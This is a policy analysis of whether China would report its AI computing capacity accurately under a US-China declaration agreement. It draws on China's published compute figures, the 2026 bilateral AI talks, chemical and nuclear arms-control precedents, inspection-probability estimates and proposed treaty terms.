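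If governments are going to count anything, chips are probably the best candidate. They are expensive, specialised and hard to make, and leading AI projects need thousands of them. Algorithms and staff are much harder to count.

These objections are stronger against caps than against declarations. An accurate chip total would still be useful to a government even if it didn't show how capable the models were, just as a plutonium figure is useful without a warhead count. The objection about better methods does mean that a declaration would go out of date faster than a plutonium figure, so yearly reports might be too slow.

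### What China already counts

China publishes totals for its computing power. The official total for the end of 2024 was 280 exaFLOPS (one exaFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations a second), of which 90 was AI computing. In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology reported that AI computing alone had reached 788 exaFLOPS by the end of June.

China can't have increased its AI computing capacity nearly ninefold in six months. The most likely explanation is that the later figure, 788 exaFLOPS, counts less precise arithmetic, which AI chips do much faster. On that basis, it is equivalent to about 800,000 H100s. If the unit were different, it could imply several times as many chips. The total isn't broken down by chip model, site or owner, so foreigners can't check it against sales records.

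The government knows more than it publishes. Since 2022 it has steered new data centres towards eight hub regions under its "East Data, West Computing" programme. In May 2025 the industry ministry issued a plan to link the country's public computing centres and give their resources standard identifiers, so that customers can find spare capacity. Such a register could supply much of a declaration's list of sites. But its purpose is to sell computing, so it could easily omit a company's private cluster or a military one.

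China also requires companies to file generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering them to the public, if the services could influence public opinion. The rules took effect in August 2023, and the regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. Its public list gives the name, company, region and date for each service.

The filings are mainly about whether a service's data and answers are acceptable, and the public list doesn't show how much computing went into a model. The rules also exempt models that a developer doesn't offer to the public in China, so a laboratory could train a very powerful model for its own research or for the army without appearing on the list. A compute declaration would most need to cover these models.

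None of these systems is a declaration to other states, but they show that collecting the information would be feasible. The industry ministry houses the office that handles China's chemical declarations, so it has experience with both chemical declarations and AI compute.

### What China has said about checking

Chinese officials have objected to location tracking, the most remote form of checking. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain possible security risks in its H20 chip, citing calls by American lawmakers to put location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. The officials were reacting to tracking that the United States would impose and control, and they might view a system run by both governments differently. Their reaction suggests, though, that they would closely scrutinise any American-made device in a Chinese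 data centre.

China prefers to discuss broader questions at the United Nations. In September 2026 a reporter asked whether the new dialogue with Washington meant that China had moved towards the narrower American approach, which focuses on safety and warnings. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. His reported answer did not mention verification.

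Chinese experts have been more specific about what they would accept, though they don't speak for the government. At a forum in Hong Kong in December 2026, several rejected calls from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow AI development, according to the Turkish report *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* (DonanımHaber). Gao Wen, who sits on a national AI advisory committee, said restrictions should apply to systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested rules like those for civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports.

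Their proposals would regulate how AI systems behave, not the amount of computing. Similarly, an airline has to report a near miss but doesn't need permission to buy more engines. A government that took this view could accept a duty to report incidents but refuse to declare its chips.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The current talks grew out of a May 2026 summit in Beijing, where the two governments agreed to start a new round on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). They held the first session in September, as part of their trade negotiations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). Economic officials rather than arms control diplomats led both sides, with Bessent representing the United States and Vice Premier He Lifeng representing China.

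During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold another round of the dialogue in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). None of these agreements requires anyone to declare chips, data centres or training runs.

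The incident channel could become a small reporting duty if the governments define it precisely. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposes that they settle which events a government must report, how quickly and with what information, and set rules for dealing with a government that fails to report. This goes further than the published agreement, but it would still cover only incidents that had already happened, so a government could report every one while keeping its computing capacity entirely secret.

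Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On 20 November Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This appears to widen a November 2024 understanding between Xi and Joe Biden that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But no written statement from the meeting included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. This promise is even harder to check than a chip total, because an inspector would have great difficulty proving that a human had made a decision.

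UDN reported that the next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, but it isn't clear from public reports whether the officials met that day or what they agreed. Bessent had said he expected the officials to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), a commentary in the Chinese magazine Caixin, also proposed that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

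Neither government seems close to discussing a count of chips. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future. A voluntary declaration would be easier to agree on than a treaty, but it would not include inspections unless the two governments negotiated them separately.

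## What the record predicts for Chinese compute declarations

If the United States and China signed a binding agreement to declare their AI compute and let inspectors check the declarations, China's record suggests that it would report some kinds of compute well and others badly or not at all. China has been most open about commercial activity under a binding treaty with inspectors, and least open about anything that shows how far its nuclear arsenal could grow. Chinese AI chips fall into both categories, sometimes in the same building.

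| Kind of compute | Closest precedent | Reports to expect | Access to expect | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial cloud data centres | Chemical industry | Yearly and on time, with some errors | Yes, with requests for fewer visits | Moderate to high |
| State-run computing hubs | Civil nuclear facilities offered to the IAEA | A list that China chooses, with little about users | Yes, at listed sites | Moderate |
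| Military and defence-linked clusters | Warheads in the NPT reports | None, or one vague total | None | High for the army's own clusters, moderate for shared ones |
| Chips obtained around export controls | The alleged biological weapons programme | Mostly left out | Only by accident | High that chips would be missing, low on how many |

### The reasons behind the forecasts

The outlook is best for commercial data centres, because declaring them would be most like a duty China already carries out. The industry ministry handles both chemicals and computing, and 500 data centres would be about a third of the number of chemical plants it has reported in a year. China would probably ask for long notice and a limit on visits. The main reason for doubt is that AI companies have more to lose from a leak than chemical companies do.

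If the declaration were voluntary, China would probably report much less, perhaps only the national total it already publishes. Even modest arrangements take time to set up. The channel for AI incidents that the two governments discussed in September was still not operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

The state-run hubs resemble China's civil nuclear facilities. China could easily produce an impressive list of the hubs from its planned register, but foreigners would struggle to tell what was missing. The list could omit the halls that serve the security services, much as China's safeguards list apparently omits the plants best suited to making weapons plutonium. A province that had paid for a half-empty centre might instead overstate its chips.

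China has never given other governments a count of its growing nuclear force, and it would probably treat military AI clusters the same way. Its 2025 white paper on arms control covers AI but avoids commitments on transparency, according to the Toda Peace Institute's *China's Expanding Arms Control Agenda and East Asian Security*. China does declare a military laboratory to the OPCW, which is the best counterexample, but the laboratory adds nothing to its striking power. The United States is also very unlikely to open the Pentagon's clusters.

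Declarations of defence-linked clusters are harder to predict. A university or cloud company may do army work on the same machines it uses for other work, and China could take a whole site off the commercial list by citing one military contract, much as it can remove facilities from its safeguards list.

Companies would have the most reason to hide chips they obtained by evading American export controls, because declaring them would mean admitting a breach. China would face the same problem over biological weapons if the American account is right. The comparison is imperfect because the companies would have broken American rules, which Beijing rejects. But a company that declared such chips could lose its supplier, and Washington would learn where its controls are failing.

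*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) cites two examples of how restricted chips reach Chinese users. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading Dell and Supermicro about the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Reuters also found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking to use restricted chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg say an AI model largely wrote the section containing these examples, but the charges and the tender documents Reuters used are public.

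Renting advanced American chips abroad has also become riskier since 15 November 2026, when the US Commerce Department released a rule against it, according to the Epoch Times report *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026). Chinese companies previously had little reason to hide these rentals, but they might now leave them off a declaration. Other countries could supply the missing figures. On the day the rule came out, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and eight other countries, including the United States, pledged to work together against the smuggling of sensitive AI technology.

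### Twenty visits to 500 sites

If China declared 500 data centres and inspectors visited 20 of them at random each year, each data centre would have a 4% chance of a visit in any year (20 ÷ 500). Its chance of at least one visit over five years would be about 18% (1 − 0.96⁵). Twenty is the most visits the chemical treaty allows in a year to ordinary plants in one country.

A cheat would care more about the next few months. Inspectors would make five visits during a banned three-month training run, so they would have a 1% chance of reaching the right site in time. If the run were spread over ten sites, they would have about a 10% chance of reaching at least one of them.

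*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that a system that detects a banned run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning".

Inspectors could improve these odds by concentrating on the sites with the most chips. In the table's scenarios, 50 of the 500 sites are large. In the risk-based version, inspectors make 15 of their 20 visits to large sites. In the last version, they monitor the large sites continuously and make all 20 visits to the others.

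| Method | Type of site | Chance of a visit in a year | Over five years | During a three-month run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Any | 4% | 18% | 1% |
| Risk-based choice | Large | 30% | 83% | 7.5% |
| Risk-based choice | Small | 1.1% | 5% | 0.3% |
| Continuous monitoring of large sites | Large | Always watched | Always watched | Always watched |
| Continuous monitoring of large sites | Small | 4.4% | 20% | 1.1% |

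Risk-based selection makes a large site more than seven times as likely to receive a visit, but it nearly exempts small sites, so a cheat who knew the method would move to one. Continuous monitoring avoids this trade-off by freeing inspectors to visit other sites. Even so, a small site would have only a 1% chance of a visit during a three-month run.

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) also recommends continuous monitoring of AI computing, with visits to sites where something looks wrong. It compares 99 verification arrangements in 33 arms control treaties and finds that inspectors from international bodies used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors sent by one state to check another.

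In a Cold War example of monitoring by people, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left. Scher and Thiergart think governments could arrange joint monitoring of a data centre's gates in less than two years. China's closest experience to this is at Haerbaling, where Japanese crews have worked for years at a site the Chinese army guards.

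Gate checks and cameras would show that nobody had removed the chips, but not what the chips were computing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) describes a partial remedy, in which an auditor sends coded questions to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use.

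The percentages in the table apply only to declared sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that the IAEA's earlier safeguards, which focused on declared nuclear facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A data centre can switch from running a shopping service to military work within hours by changing only its software, whereas a chemical plant would need new equipment that an inspector might notice. Dodge and Hochberg write that such a switch involves "no inspectable change in inventory". If inspectors gave the 120 hours' notice that ordinary chemical plants receive, the operator could stop a banned run long before they arrived.

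Unlike a chemical declaration, a chip count would also show how well American export controls were working. If China declared more chips than licensed sales and its own factories could explain, Washington would have evidence of smuggling. If it declared very few, Washington would conclude that the controls were succeeding. American officials could use either result to argue for tighter controls. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire expected China to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. An official declaration would test that estimate.

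An agreement between two governments would also let China's main rival read China's declarations directly. Daley explains that the rival could use data about how a cluster runs to infer how quickly China could mobilise its computing, where the bottlenecks are, and which sites do national security work. The rival could store the data and analyse it again later with better AI.

He expects this to create a cycle in which each government limits what it reveals for fear of spying, and the other becomes more doubtful and demands more access, which increases the fear. American and Chinese negotiators are already close to that cycle. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes their AI talks as vulnerable to concerns about access, verification and security.

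Baker is more optimistic about states disclosing locations. Nearly all states have told the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. These precedents are less reassuring about China, which has never exchanged a list of its nuclear weapon bases with another state.

Inspecting AI would also require different staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that OPCW and IAEA inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer on advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They expect AI inspection procedures to need continual revision because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, whereas the chemical treaty's 1997 procedures still mostly work.

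Sales records give inspectors a better starting point for checking chips than for checking most nuclear equipment, because chip supply is more concentrated. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI chip supply chain depend on one to three companies, while every controlled nuclear item has at least six manufacturers worldwide.

### Optimists and pessimists

The optimistic case is that China already has the experience that compute declarations would require. Hundreds of its factories have probably received OPCW inspectors, and its officials know how to collect company data, meet a deadline and host a foreign team. China has also shown some interest in verification. From 2014 to 2017 it was an observer in an international project on how to verify nuclear disarmament. Meier and Staack think technical talks on verification would be a sensible way to engage China. They also write that it prefers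 binding agreements between governments, with as little intrusion as possible.

The strongest argument against extending this record to AI is that the inspected factories were never central to China's military plans, and AI may be. Meier and Staack themselves write that China stalls on limits for technologies, such as hypersonic weapons, that it hopes to use against American strengths. China's experienced officials can file a good compute declaration only if the leadership wants one.

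Pessimists expect China to treat compute as it treated plutonium, reporting until the figures became strategically useful and then stopping. McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China at Joe Biden's National Security Council, calls China's record of keeping arms control commitments "poor". He says that at AI talks in 2024 the United States sent technical experts, while China sent diplomats who complained about export controls. He concludes that China would be unlikely to abide by an agreement that constrained its AI, and that nobody could verify one.

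Dodge and Hochberg go further, arguing that Beijing wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat while American courts hold American companies to the rules. As a warning, the R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* notes that Japan left the naval treaties in 1934, after its rivals had spent years designing their fleets around the limits, and that the Soviet Union secretly built biological weapons after signing the ban.

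These arguments are weaker on China's record than on its motives. McGuire's article names no arms control commitment that China broke. Dodge and Hochberg rely on trade agreements, on Germany after the First World War and on the Soviet Union. China's lapse in plutonium reporting is better evidence than anything they cite, but those reports were voluntary, and China kept filing the chemical declarations it was legally required to make. R Street's warning applies mainly to limits. If both countries only had to declare their chips, an honest government would give up some secrecy but could still build as much as it liked.

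China also boasts about its national computing total, something it never did about plutonium. This suggests that the total is not a secret, although the types of chip and their owners may be. If China stopped publishing the total just as its own chip factories expanded, the pessimists would have a close parallel to 2017. For now, the pessimists have the better case on military clusters and smuggled chips, but not on ordinary cloud data centres.

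### Terms that would suit China's record

Declarations should be mandatory, with fixed dates and a standard form, because China's only outright lapse was in a voluntary report. Weak agreements are common, and researchers at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) found that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight.

Baker recommends starting with a limited system that has the authority to grow, because the strongest nuclear inspection systems all replaced weaker ones. That advice calls for caution with China, where the IAEA was still inspecting very few facilities more than 30 years after their agreement took effect. A compute agreement should therefore set dates for adding sites and checks, so that expansion doesn't depend on a new negotiation.

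The United States and China should have the same duties, even though the United States has far more compute. Arms control with China made progress when Chinese leaders thought other countries were moving towards their ideas, according to *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability*. An article on the American law and national security site Lawfare traces some of China's suspicion of arms control to the nuclear test bans, which China saw as rules written by powers that had finished their own testing. Beijing would see a cap that froze the American lead in AI in much the same way. China would find equal declarations without a cap easier to accept, but American companies would have to admit inspectors too.

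China would also want some assurance that the United States would stay in an agreement. China helped negotiate the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States left in 2018. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how Iran complied at first and then reduced its compliance as American sanctions intensified.

Inspections should begin at commercial sites, where China's record is strongest. The number of visits should grow with the number of declared sites, unlike under the chemical treaty, which sets a fixed ceiling. Inspectors should come from an international body. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that states have used their own inspectors 95% of the time in two-country treaties, but nearly all the inspectors China has admitted came from the OPCW or the IAEA. After the *Yinhe* incident, China would also find it easier to dismiss an American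 team's findings as political than an international team's.

Military sites need their own rules, because otherwise either government could hide any cluster by calling it military. Each government could report one total for its military chips without giving locations, and tell the other within days when a commercial site became military. Inspectors couldn't check the total, but they could check that chips leaving a commercial site matched the reported transfer. China would probably resist even this, and the Pentagon might too. A fixed allowance of undeclared chips for each country would be simpler, but it would have to be large enough for both militaries to accept and small enough that the declarations were still useful.

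The penalty for a missing report should be automatic, because governments are slow to respond to lapses. Russia halted inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in August 2022, but the United States did not revoke Russian inspectors' visas until June 2023, according to Wasil and colleagues. Daley suggests escalating penalties, such as extra inspections and then the loss of market access. An agreement could, for example, allow a month's grace, since many states file their chemical declarations a little late. It could then double the number of inspections and, after six months, let the other government suspend its own reports and chip sales.

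Automatic penalties also remove the need for one government to accuse another. That need is one reason no country has ever used the chemical treaty's challenge inspections. But automatic penalties would give China a reason not to sign, and losing access to American chips will matter less as China makes more of its own.
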